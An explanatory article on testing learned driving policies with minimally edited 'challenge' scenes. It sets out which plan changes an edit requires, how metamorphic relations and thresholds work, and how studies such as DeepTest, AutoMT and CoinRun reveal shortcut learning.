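# Challenge inputs for learned driving policies: testing whether behaviour changes as a small change in the scene requires

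## What is a challenge input, and why is a good driving score not enough?

A challenge input is a test case for a learned driving policy, a trained model that maps camera images and a few other readings to a planned path for a car. The tester takes a scene that the policy handled well and changes as little of it as possible, knowing how the car should behave after the change. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead, and the policy earns a high score by planning to slow down. The tester then erases the pedestrian from the images and leaves the rest of the street unchanged. If nothing else calls for slowing, the car should carry on at its normal speed. A policy that slows as before was probably responding to something else, perhaps a crosswalk or the fact that the car was already losing speed. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, using a few hundred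 recorded frames to compare the plans of six released policies with and without one pedestrian.

The original scene in such a test is a rewarded example, meaning an input on which the policy's output scored well by a reward, a benchmark metric or agreement with a human driver. The original and its modified copy form a challenge pair. In a must-change pair, the modification makes a different behaviour correct, as when a pedestrian appears in the car's path or disappears from it. In a must-not-change pair, the correct behaviour stays the same. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its own planner with both kinds. It removed lead vehicles and inserted pedestrians, which should alter a driving decision, and changed the weather and lighting, which should not.

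A policy responds faithfully if its output changes when the modification requires it, in the required direction and by enough, and otherwise stays the same. Both cases need testing, because a policy that ignores pedestrians gets a perfect score for steadiness in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and a zero for sensitivity to hazards.

To measure how far an edit moved a plan, testers often use the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of two planned paths. For paths y and y′ with T points each,

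ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖yₜ − y′ₜ‖.

An ADE near zero means the policy planned nearly the same path both times. A large ADE means the path changed, but it doesn't show whether the path moved away from the pedestrian or towards them.

### What the policy receives, and how it learns

The car that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle. *DriveZero* (2026), a camera-only planner, takes typical inputs: the current images from several cameras, the ego vehicle's motion, and a navigation command. Many policies also take a few earlier frames. The usual output is a short list of waypoints, each with a position and sometimes a heading. A common format covers the next four seconds with one waypoint every half second. Other policies output steering and braking directly.

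Most policies learn at least partly by imitation. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form, engineers take observations and expert actions from recorded drives and train a network to predict the expert's action from the observation. In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. The *DriveZero* planner combined the two methods. It learned from recorded frames to reproduce paths that came from a teacher model trained by reinforcement learning.

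Two recent types of policy appear repeatedly in the tests. A vision-language-action model (VLA) builds on a model trained on images and text, and can often write out its reasoning before it plans. A world-action model (WAM) builds on a video-generation model and learns to predict both how the scene will develop and what path to take, although some WAMs skip the video prediction when in use. Developers hope this prior training will help the policies handle rare situations. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) put hazards in the paths of four VLAs and two WAMs and found that the models reacted weakly.

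Evaluators score driving policies in open loop or closed loop. In open loop, the policy plans from a recorded moment, and an evaluator compares the plan with what the human driver did next, without the car ever following the plan. In closed loop, the policy's actions change what it observes next, so a small error can grow, or the policy can correct it. NAVSIM, the benchmark behind many current claims, falls between the two. It queries the policy once, on a real frame, and simulates the resulting four-second plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort, multiplied by one gate for avoiding at-fault collisions and another for staying on the drivable area. On the first version of NAVSIM, the human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 and the *SparseWAM* planner scores 92.6.

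### One score, several possible causes

A score of this kind depends on the plan and the scene, but not on which features of the scene produced the plan. Two policies that return the same plans on every benchmark scene therefore receive the same score, even if one responds to pedestrians and the other to crosswalks. More scenes of the same sort would not help much, because the cues occur together in ordinary traffic. Pedestrians cross at crosswalks, brake lights come on in front of red signals, and a human driver has usually begun to slow by the time the hazard is close. A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. A policy that relies on a shortcut will do well as long as the cue and the reason occur together.

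A policy can also stay safe without responding to the hazard. Yang, Huang and colleagues point out that a policy which plans short paths everywhere will rarely reach a pedestrian, and so can score as well as one that yields. DiffusionDrive, one of the six policies they tested, typically planned half the distance that the human driver covered. We cannot tell from the score whether it would remain safe if further training lengthened its plans.

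A challenge input is a scene designed to separate the cue a policy may be following from the reason its behaviour is correct. The competing explanations of the policy's good behaviour must predict different plans for the scene, but the scene need not be likely.

### Causal confusion

Imitation is particularly open to shortcuts, because a driver's earlier actions leave traces in what the policy observes later. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical policies. Policy A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both policies fit the training data well, but policy A has learned to brake when the light is on. When policy A drives by itself, no human brakes first to turn on the light, so the car does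 not stop for a pedestrian. Policy A treats an effect of braking as its cause, and it drives worse than policy B although it has more information. Testing it on held-out recordings would not reveal this, because the light accompanies the braking there too.

They then produced the fault deliberately by adding the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games (in the games, as a small symbol on the screen). They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations with and without this addition. All the networks reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When they controlled the task or game themselves, the networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse.

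For driving, de Haan and colleagues drew on earlier results by Wang and co-workers in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had nearly twice the collisions, 6.49 against 3.38. One would expect this pattern from causal confusion, but the results don't quite demonstrate it, because nobody changed the history while holding the rest of the scene fixed and checked how the plan responded.

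Their proposed remedy relies on intervention. To find out whether the light causes the expert to brake, one could turn it on or off and watch how the expert responds. A challenge pair tests the policy in the same way.

Later work found the problem in more realistic driving and identified more specific forms of it. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) confirmed it on a new benchmark, NoCrash, and described the "inertia problem", in which a policy that has stopped tends to stay stopped because low speed correlates with not accelerating in the training data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addressed policies that mostly repeat the previous action.

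A more recent audit suggests that the fault can be occasional, which makes it harder to find. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested SparseDrive, a planner trained by imitation. They deleted detected road users from its internal representation one at a time and measured how far each deletion moved the plan. They used geometry and time to collision to decide which road users could physically matter. On average, the relevant road users had 9.5 times the influence of the irrelevant ones, but in individual frames an irrelevant one could move the plan as far as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant road users changed the standard open-loop measures by less than 0.1 m, so a developer who watched only those measures would have missed both the fault and its repair.

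### Driving well without looking

The best-known example of a good driving score achieved without cameras comes from nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives on which researchers compared planners in open loop. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network called Ego-MLP using only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and driving command, which the field calls ego status. Its plans were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's path over the first three seconds. UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based planners of the time, averaged 0.46 m and 0.37 m when they were also given ego status.

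A network without cameras can match the score, but this does not prove that planners with cameras don't use them, so Li and colleagues also altered the inputs to VAD. When they blanked every camera image, the part of the model that detects objects failed completely, but the average error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the reported speed while leaving the images intact raised the error to 3.19 m. The cameras did contribute something, since blanking the images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the rate of collisions with the kerb from 2.47% to 3.71%. But the plan came mostly from the car's own motion. The dataset explains much of this, because 73.9% of it is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

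These planners are now old, and newer benchmarks reflect the criticism. NAVSIM excludes near-trivial scenes and does not score planners by their distance from the human path. A network given only ego status scores just 66.4 on it, against 93.7 for DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner. But *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced DrivoR's live camera input with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features contain the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but nothing about current traffic. After some retraining, the planner still scored 91.1.

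The starting speed is part of the explanation. If the human driver had already begun to brake when the test frame was taken, the ego status shows this, and the policy needs only a memory of the crosswalk ahead to continue the manoeuvre for four seconds.

The effect depends on the benchmark. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test where every route begins from a standstill, the version with memories scored 34.7 and the one with cameras 61.0. The gap was much smaller on HUGSIM, which is also closed-loop but has mostly straight routes, where the scores were 32.2 and 36.4. It was large again, 28.1 against 53.8, in safety tests for which the developers of the RealEngine simulator had inserted extra road users into recorded scenes. Löwens and colleagues conclude that future benchmarks should contain such inserted road users, so that a planner has to react. Their experiment concerns what NAVSIM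 rewards and does not show what the ordinary DrivoR, with its cameras on, responds to. Testing that requires editing the scene in front of the cameras.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning can have the same problem, even though the policy no longer copies a driver, because the reward depends on the outcome, whatever feature of the situation led to it. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that varied in every way except that the coin always lay at the right-hand end. Once the agents were good at the game, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still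 dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so training scores could not distinguish the two goals, but moving the coin did. The experimenters then tested between two versions of the wrong goal, heading for the wall that closes each level and simply moving right, by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

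Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was for. An earlier write-up by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, has the older name in its title. The agents were not wholly indifferent to the coin, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would. In a replication in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often a player hits the coin in passing, picked it up in 55.50%, so much of the trained agent's apparent success was accidental.

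The habit was also fairly easy to prevent. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed. A two-dimensional game with one perfectly reliable shortcut is very different from a city street, but it is useful because the experimenters knew exactly which two explanations of the agent's behaviour were possible.

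### Near misses, contrast sets and counterfactual pairs

Learning from a minimal difference is much older than learned driving. In his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. Besides good examples, the teacher gave it near misses, such as the same three blocks with the two uprights pushed together. Because a near miss differs only slightly from a real arch, the program could infer that the difference mattered, in this case that an arch needs a gap between its uprights.

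Fifty years after Winston used near misses to teach, Matt Gardner and colleagues (2020) used small differences to test language models. They asked experts to make small edits by hand to existing test examples, usually changing the right answer, and called the results contrast sets. For instance, adding a sarcastic "Yeah, right!" to a favourable film review makes it unfavourable. A model that still labels the edited review as positive got the original right without identifying what made that label correct.

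In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) applied the method to robots that follow spoken-style instructions. They sorted their edits by whether the instruction or the scene changes, and by whether the expected behaviour changes too. The second distinction separates must-change pairs from must-not-change pairs. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to push blocks around a table. When the experimenters replaced "right" with "left" in an instruction, the policy still pushed the block to the right. They also wanted to save work, since moving one block between trials is easier than laying out a new table.

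Driving researchers have not settled on one name. Theodoridis and colleagues use "counterfactual pair" for a real scene and a copy showing what the cameras would have recorded had one object been there. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) also call their inserted hazards counterfactual. Researchers from software engineering prefer "source test case" and "follow-up test case", as in *AutoMT* (2025). These terms come from metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate across altered inputs. "Contrast set" is used mainly in work on language and robots.

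## Which response does a small change require, and what does a wrong response prove?

Let f be the policy, x the original scene and x′ its edited copy. The policy returns two plans, f(x) and f(x′), and the tester checks whether they satisfy a required relation R. If the edit changes the lighting, R might require the two plans to lie within half a metre of each other. If the edit places a pedestrian in the path, R might require the second plan to be shorter than the first and to end before reaching the pedestrian.

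### From a broken relation to a wrong plan

The argument from a violation of R to a fault in the policy takes five lines.

1. If f(x) is correct for x and f(x′) is correct for x′, then R holds between them.
2. R does not hold.
3. So at least one of the two plans is wrong.
4. f(x) is correct.
5. So f(x′) is wrong.

Line 1 is a claim about driving and does not depend on the policy. It must hold for every pair of correct plans, which is hard to satisfy because a scene often allows several. A driver who encounters a person standing in the lane can brake or, if there is room, steer around them. A relation that accepted only braking would count a safe swerve as a fault. Theodoridis and colleagues avoid this by judging the outcome. On their NAVSIM scenes, a plan passes if it causes no collision and stays on the drivable area, whichever manoeuvre it uses.

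Line 4 requires a rewarded original. Without one, the argument stops at line 3, and the tester knows only that at least one response in the pair is wrong. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) has this limitation because it monitors a car during driving. It edits each camera frame, for example by darkening or mirroring it, and runs the driving network a second time on the result. Nobody has scored the network's output for the live frame, so a mismatch could mean that only the output for the edited frame is wrong. *MARMOT* therefore treats the size of the mismatch as a measure of uncertainty and raises an alarm when it grows unusually large. A tester who works from recordings can avoid this limitation by choosing rewarded originals.

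Choosing originals that the policy handles correctly also rules out the explanation that it cannot handle the street at all. The failure comes from a difference between the two inputs, which is either the intended change or an edit artefact, an unintended trace of the editing.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing for ordinary software in a 1998 technical report, now available as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). They built new test cases from "(apparently) successful" ones to look for errors that the successful ones had not revealed. Success in driving may also be only apparent, because a reward is evidence for line 4 but does not prove it. A policy that samples its plans at random can also earn a reward by chance. If it draws a good plan half the time and the tester keeps only the good draws, about half of them will turn bad on the second query, even if the edit changed nothing.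 Yang and colleagues dealt with this for DiffusionDrive by fixing the random seed, so that both queries used the same noise. For a policy with memory, Ayerdi and colleagues note that the tester would have to save the policy's internal state and restore it before the second query.

The conclusion in line 5 applies only to the plan for x′. The plan for the original scene is still correct, but after the failure we can no longer assume that the policy produced it for the right reason. Causal confusion is only one possible explanation for the failure.

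### Four outcomes

In must-change and must-not-change pairs alike, the plan may change or stay the same, which gives four outcomes.

| | The plan changes | The plan stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **A change is required** | Correct if the direction and size are right | Fault: the policy missed a hazard, or its removal |
| **No change is required** | Fault: the policy reacted to something irrelevant | Correct |

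The upper left cell needs the extra condition because a plan can change in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues show a scene in which DiffusionDriveV2 planned to drive further with a pedestrian in view than with the pedestrian erased.

To use the table, a tester must know which row a pair belongs to, and this is not always obvious. Theodoridis and colleagues settle it by placing the object on the path that the human driver took, at the point the front bumper would reach between half a second and two seconds later. They then score two of the policy's plans in the edited scene, one made without the object present and one made with it. The first plan's score shows how the policy would have done if it had ignored the object, and the difference between the two scores is the effect of its reaction.

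For the pedestrians that Yang and colleagues erase, a policy should react if the plan it makes without the pedestrian would pass within 1 m of where the pedestrian went. This gap is measured after subtracting 1 m for half the car's width and 0.4 m for the person. If the gap is larger, erasing the pedestrian should not change the plan. The same pedestrian can therefore require a reaction from a policy that plans a long path but not from one that would have stopped short anyway.

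Checking whether a reaction is required greatly changes the number of failures recorded. In one study, researchers ran six policies on 246 NAVSIM scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, using the car's recorded speed and two substituted speeds for each scene. A reaction was required in 787 of the 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed. At the recorded speeds alone, it was required in only 53 of 1,476, mostly because the car was standing still. A tester who assumed that every nearby pedestrian requires a reaction would have recorded hundreds of correct plans as failures.

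### Nearly identical scenes can require different plans

When two inputs are almost the same but the plans are very different, we still need R to tell whether the policy is at fault. The difference alone is enough to show a fault with adversarial examples, which are images to which an attacker has added a little noise so that a classifier gives a different answer. The picture still shows the same thing, so the answer should not have changed.

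In traffic, a small change in the input often requires a large change in behaviour, contrary to the argument's assumption. When a light turns red, only a small patch of the image changes, but the correct plan switches from driving on to stopping. A policy that gave nearly the same plan for red and green lights would be dangerous. Conversely, turning day into night alters almost every pixel but doesn't move the road, so the correct path stays the same. The number of altered pixels is therefore a poor guide to how much the plan should change.

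Distance to a pedestrian gives a case that we can work out. A car that travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it must stop 2 m short of a pedestrian who stands d metres ahead, it has d − 2 metres available, so the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2(d − 2)).

Yang and colleagues use this formula to grade how dangerous a scene is, setting d − 2 to at least 0.5 m so that the result stays finite at very short distances. At 8 m/s, about 29 km/h, a pedestrian at 12 m requires 64/20 = 3.2 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking. A pedestrian at 6 m requires 64/8 = 8 m/s², which is about as hard as testers expect a car to brake. Theodoridis and colleagues repeated their analysis without the scenes in which braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision, and the rule-based driver in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action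 Models* (2026) never brakes harder than that. Moving the pedestrian 6 m closer therefore makes a modest difference to the image but changes the correct response from routine braking to the limit of what the car can do.

A short delay increases the distance the car needs to stop. The same rule-based driver waits half a second after the pedestrian comes into view before it brakes, and at 8 m/s the car covers 4 m in that time. Stopping for the pedestrian at 12 m now requires braking at 5.3 m/s² instead of 3.2. The car cannot stop in time for the pedestrian at 6 m. Even if it braked at 8 m/s² over the remaining 2 m, it would still be moving at 5.7 m/s on contact. A tester therefore cannot reasonably require a collision-free plan in that scene, though a plan that reduced the speed of impact would still be better than one that did not.

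The formula also shows what "by enough" means. Suppose a policy plans four seconds ahead, as is common, and would continue at 8 m/s on a clear road. A plan that brakes correctly for the pedestrian at 12 m stops after 10 m, and its ADE from the clear-road plan is 9.5 m. For the pedestrian at 6 m, the ADE is 14.1 m. Yang and colleagues count a plan as having moved once the displacement reaches 0.5 m. That threshold is sensible for detecting any reaction, but a plan that moved by only 0.5 m in either scene would end in a collision. So they separately check whether the movement gained any distance from the pedestrian.

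Thresholds thus limit the claim but do not refute it. A policy is at fault if it changes its plan when two nearly identical inputs require the same one, or keeps its plan when they require different ones. The tester needs an independent reason to believe that one of these cases applies, and near the threshold there may be none. For example, when a light turns yellow as the car approaches, stopping and continuing are both defensible at some distances, and a pair of inputs from that range cannot show whether the policy is faulty.

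A test can also go beyond a single pair and check whether the response grows with the danger. Yang and colleagues compute the rank correlation between the required deceleration and the safety that a policy gains from seeing the pedestrian. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a driver who already yields at every level of danger has little room to yield more. The recorded human drivers reached only 0.13 for this reason.

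### Why a pass proves less than a failure

Metamorphic testing began as a response to what software engineers call the oracle problem, which is that for many programs, nobody can say what the right output is for an arbitrary input. For example, we may not know the sine of 12, but we know that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so we can test a program that computes sines by running it on 12 and on π − 12 and comparing the results. A rule like this, which states how outputs must relate when inputs change in a given way, is called a metamorphic relation. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues use the sine example in their survey of the field.

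If the two results differ, the program has a fault, but it may still have one if they agree. A program that returned zero for every input would pass, as would one that always returned twice the correct value. Agreement rules out only errors that would make the two results differ.

Two driving plans can agree and both lead off the road. Starting from an original scene x where the policy's plan was rewarded rules this out when the changed scene x′ requires the same plan. If f(x) is correct and f(x′) matches it to within a tolerance that driving allows, then f(x′) is correct too. But passing this test does not show what the policy was responding to, since a policy that ignores the scene entirely would also pass.

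When the policy is required to change its behaviour, a pass can prove even less. Many relations specify only a direction, such as "slow down", and a policy can slow down but still hit a pedestrian added to the scene. It can also brake for the wrong reason, such as a smudge that the editing software left around the pedestrian. Testers can detect insufficient braking by checking for a collision. To rule out the smudge as the cause, they need another pair of scenes in which the edited version contains the smudge but no pedestrian.

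One sound failure disproves a general claim such as "This policy brakes for pedestrians in its path." A pass confirms the claim only for one pedestrian, on one street, at one speed. However, a single failure does not show how often the policy fails. To estimate that, the tester needs many pairs and an account of how they were chosen.

### How much difference to allow

A car has no single correct steering angle, so almost every pair would violate a relation that required exactly the same angle before and after a change of weather. But a relation that allowed a wide margin would miss real errors. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) faced this choice in DeepTest, an early tool for testing driving networks with altered images.

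They tested three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network predicted only the steering angle. DeepTest altered the camera images by changing brightness or contrast, by blurring, shifting, scaling, shearing or rotating them, or by adding fog or rain. It also searched for combinations of edits that activated parts of the network which earlier tests had left inactive. An altered image passed if

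(θ̂ − θ′)² ≤ λ · MSE,

where θ̂ is the angle that the human driver chose in the original scene, θ′ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester sets λ. A network that is inaccurate to begin with gets a wider margin.

The number of reported errors, over all three networks, depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Fog | Rain | Combined edits | Simple edits |
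|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 23,391 |
| 3 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 2,414 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3 |

For rain and the simple edits, the result depends largely on the choice of λ. The fog errors depend less on λ, because many exceeded even the widest margin. But Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog errors at λ = 5, so they are mostly evidence about one network.

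Tian and colleagues settled on λ = 5, inspected the 6,339 reports by hand and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, a judgement they describe as subjective. They inspected only reported errors, so they could not tell how many real errors stayed within the margin, which is the other side of the trade-off.

DeepTest's formula also compares f(x′), the network's angle for the edited image, with the human's angle for the original. The network's own angle for the original, f(x), enters only through the average. An image that the network had already misjudged could therefore count as an error even if the edit did not change the output. This was not the usual case, since the mean squared error was 0.41 on the edited images counted as errors and 0.035 on their originals. Accepting only originals with a small error would have ruled it out.

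Some edits change the correct answer. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the human driver's steering angle may no longer fit what the image shows. DeepTest therefore discards any simple edit that raises the network's average error by more than a set amount (0.03 for the simple edits in the table). This rule removes edits that change the correct answer, but it would also remove an edit that keeps the answer the same and makes the network fail nearly every time, which is the weakness a tester most wants to find. Tian and colleagues did not apply the rule to fog and rain, because they reasoned that weather should not change the steering angle. If they had, the rule would have discarded fog for Epoch, whose error rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

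Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected to DeepTest's images, in which rain consisted of lines drawn over a dry scene and fog looked like smoke mixed into a dimmed photograph. They argued that when a network fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They trained an image generator on frames from online videos of heavy snow and hard rain, and used it to convert sunny recordings into snowy and rainy ones. They compared the network's steering angle for each converted image with its angle for the original, and counted the pair as inconsistent if the angles differed by more than a fixed bound.

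This yielded thousands of inconsistencies in three Udacity networks. The test compares steering directly within each pair and uses no human steering angles, so it can run on unlabelled video. Without those angles, however, it supports the argument only as far as line 3. It would count a network as inconsistent whether the network steered badly in sunshine and well in snow or the reverse.

### Staying the same, rising and falling

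Both tools checked only steering, and for steering it is reasonable to expect that snow changes nothing. Speed is another matter. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, collected 13 relations from earlier work and sorted them by what the output should do. Write s for a quantity such as speed or steering angle in the original run, and s′ for the same quantity in the edited run. With a fraction θ that the tester chooses, the three types are

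- invariance: |s′ − s| ≤ θs
- increase: s′ ≥ (1 + θ)s
- decrease: s′ ≤ (1 − θ)s

or the same with a fixed amount in place of the fraction. Their experiments required speed to fall by at least 20% when rain or darkness set in, or when a pedestrian or vehicle appeared ahead. Steering had to stay within one degree when the weather changed.

Rain therefore belongs to both rows of the table of outcomes, since it must lower the speed and leave the steering unchanged. This is a problem for testing policies that output a planned path, because waypoints depend on both speed and steering. If a car planning to travel at 8 m/s slows by 20% along exactly the same line, its four-second plan shifts by an ADE of 3.6 m. A test that required the waypoints to stay the same in rain would count this correct slowing as a fault. The tester has to measure where the path goes separately from how quickly the car moves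 along it.

The timing of the difference also matters. A car has no reason to brake yet for a pedestrian 80 m away. Yousefizadeh and colleagues therefore compare the runs only during a "critical interval", when the response is due. For a pedestrian, this is while the person is close, and for rain it is the whole run. They first align the two recordings in time, because one car may stop a little earlier than the other. In the test scenes of *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, and in the paired control scenes nobody does. The rule-based driver slows to 4 m/s before the obstacle in both, because somebody might be behind it. Slowing down in the control scene is therefore correct, and the two drives should differ only after the pedestrian comes into view.

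Not all of the 13 relations are convincing. One requires a car that is avoiding an obstacle to keep its steering unchanged when the obstacle becomes larger, although a larger obstacle may well call for a wider swerve. The 20% rule is too lenient. A car that slows from 8 to 6.4 m/s for a pedestrian 12 m ahead satisfies it, yet reaches the pedestrian in less than two seconds. Yousefizadeh and colleagues reply that relations need not be perfect to be useful, and the experts who reviewed the violations found in the study considered most of them real safety risks. That is a good defence of using the method to look for problems, but a violation is proof only if line 1 is true of that particular pair.

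Their main contribution is a way to find violations with few simulations. Each simulated run took about two minutes, so they could not try every combination of scene and edit. They used a cooperative co-evolutionary search, which maintains one population of scenes and another of edits. The search combines members of the two, runs the pairs in the CARLA driving simulator and measures how badly the driving system breaks the relation. Scenes and edits involved in severe violations are more likely to produce variants for the next round, and a separate rule removes near-duplicates. Limited to about 200 simulations, this search found more violations, and more varied ones, than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm.

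Such a search looks for the worst cases, so the number of violations it finds is not a failure rate. It also scores each pair only by the size of the mismatch, so a pair can score highly because the system drove badly in the original run. Restricting the search to originals that the system handled well would be simple and would make each violation easier to interpret.

A later version looks for pairs on which two releases of the same driving system differ. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, start the search from scenes that the system has encountered in operation and penalise candidates that stray far from them. They also define a relation as an implication: if the inputs are related as intended, the outputs must be related as required. If the edit fails and the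 pedestrian never appears in the picture, the inputs are not related as intended, so the pair can't be used to judge the driving system.

### Taking relations from traffic rules

Experts wrote all of these relations by hand, and there are few of them. *AutoMT* instead uses language models to derive relations from official rulebooks, drawing on 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. Three language models turned each rule into a statement of how the car should respond when something appears or conditions change on a given type of road. For example, from the rule about stopping at a steady red light, they derived the relation that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if a red light appears at the roadside. An automatic check then kept the most consistent candidate for each rule. Other models matched the relations to recorded scenes and edited the images accordingly.

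Three specialists in metamorphic testing rated whether each relation matched its rule. They agreed or strongly agreed that it did in 93.3% of the ratings for Germany and 94.4% for California. Agreement among the specialists was almost perfect for California but moderate for Germany, where some signs were unfamiliar and the translation was sometimes ambiguous.

They objected to a relation that required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, since the car might already be driving at 40, and to one that required it to keep its current speed at a green light, since it might be standing still. In both cases, the correct response again depends on a threshold, this time in the car's own speed. *AutoMT* tries to avoid such errors by matching a relation only to scenes that suit it, such as those in which the car exceeds the posted limit.

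The editing was a bigger obstacle than the rules. Only 40.7% of the edited German scenes and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed all the automatic checks, and most of the rest failed because the intended change was not properly visible. *AutoMT* tested six driving networks on the valid pairs, each network predicting speed and steering. The networks violated its relations in 9.1% to 27.8% of cases, depending on the network and the region. Nine relations written by experts produced lower violation rates for every network in both regions, between 4.9% and 16.3%. *AutoMT* also made 46 kinds of edit, compared with 9 for the expert relations.

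A higher violation rate makes a testing tool more useful only if the violations are real. To check this, the developers showed 118 pairs to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the predicted motion was reasonable. The drivers' judgement matched the tool's in 66.2% of cases. In 14.8% the tool reported a violation and the drivers saw none, and in 19% the drivers saw a violation that the tool did not report. The drivers rejected about one in three of the reported violations, and the tool missed about two in five of the cases that they considered unreasonable.

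One of the misses came from the red-light relation. The tool added a red light and the network slowed down, which satisfied the relation. But the drivers expected the car to stop, as the original rule requires. The translated relation only required slowing down, because the fixed list of responses contained "slow down" but not "stop". In one of the false alarms, the tool added snow and the network kept its speed, which the drivers found acceptable in those conditions.

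Agreement among the drivers was also only fair, with a kappa of 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Some of the mismatch therefore reflects uncertainty about how the car should have behaved. For pairs with that uncertainty, line 1 has no firm support, no matter who or what wrote the relation. The argument is strongest for edits where the right response is hard to dispute, such as placing a person directly in the car's path with enough distance left to stop.

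## How is a driving scene changed in one respect only?

A tester usually has to alter recorded camera images to place a person in a car's path. Any other change to the scene could also explain what the policy does, so the edit should be as small as possible. An edit may be small because it changes few pixels, only one object, or only one fact that matters to a driver.

These measures can disagree. For *SparseWAM*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues made 400 edited images of each of four kinds: the vehicle ahead removed, a pedestrian inserted, night, and heavy rain. They then passed each original x and its edited copy x′ through several image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers z, and computed how far the edit shifted the result:

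S = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖.

| Encoder | Average shift, object edits | Average shift, night and rain |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 VAE | 0.206 | 1.061 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 |
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 |
| SparseWAM's own encoder | 0.736 | 0.520 |

The Wan2.2 VAE compresses video frames so that a decoder can reconstruct them. Changing the weather or lighting alters its encoding five times as much as adding or removing a road user. Only SparseWAM's encoder, which was trained to support planning, shows a larger change when a road user is added or removed.

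Counting objects is closer to what a tester wants, but two edits that each add one object can require different behaviour. In *CoLT-Drive*, Tang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted 50 types of obstacle into 29 driving scenes. A plastic bag and a fallen tree are each one object, but a driver can pass the bag with some caution and has to stop or find another route for the tree. Deciding which actions are acceptable after an edit also takes some judgement. Three reviewers independently listed the acceptable actions for each image that still had its surrounding traffic, and their lists were identical for 78.5% of those images.

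In a challenge pair, the size of an edit is judged by how much it changes the meaning of the scene. Even a small edit may have to alter more pixels than the object covers, because removing a pedestrian also requires removing the pedestrian's shadow.

### Erasing an object

To erase a pedestrian, Yang and colleagues first locate the person by projecting the dataset's annotated three-dimensional box into the camera image, because the ready-made two-dimensional boxes were unreliable for people who were close and partly hidden. A segmentation network, SAM, then traces the person's outline, which they widen by 9 pixels. Another network, LaMa, fills the widened outline with plausible background. One of the six policies also uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, so for that policy they delete the laser points inside the three-dimensional box. Otherwise the pedestrian would still appear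 in the LiDAR data.

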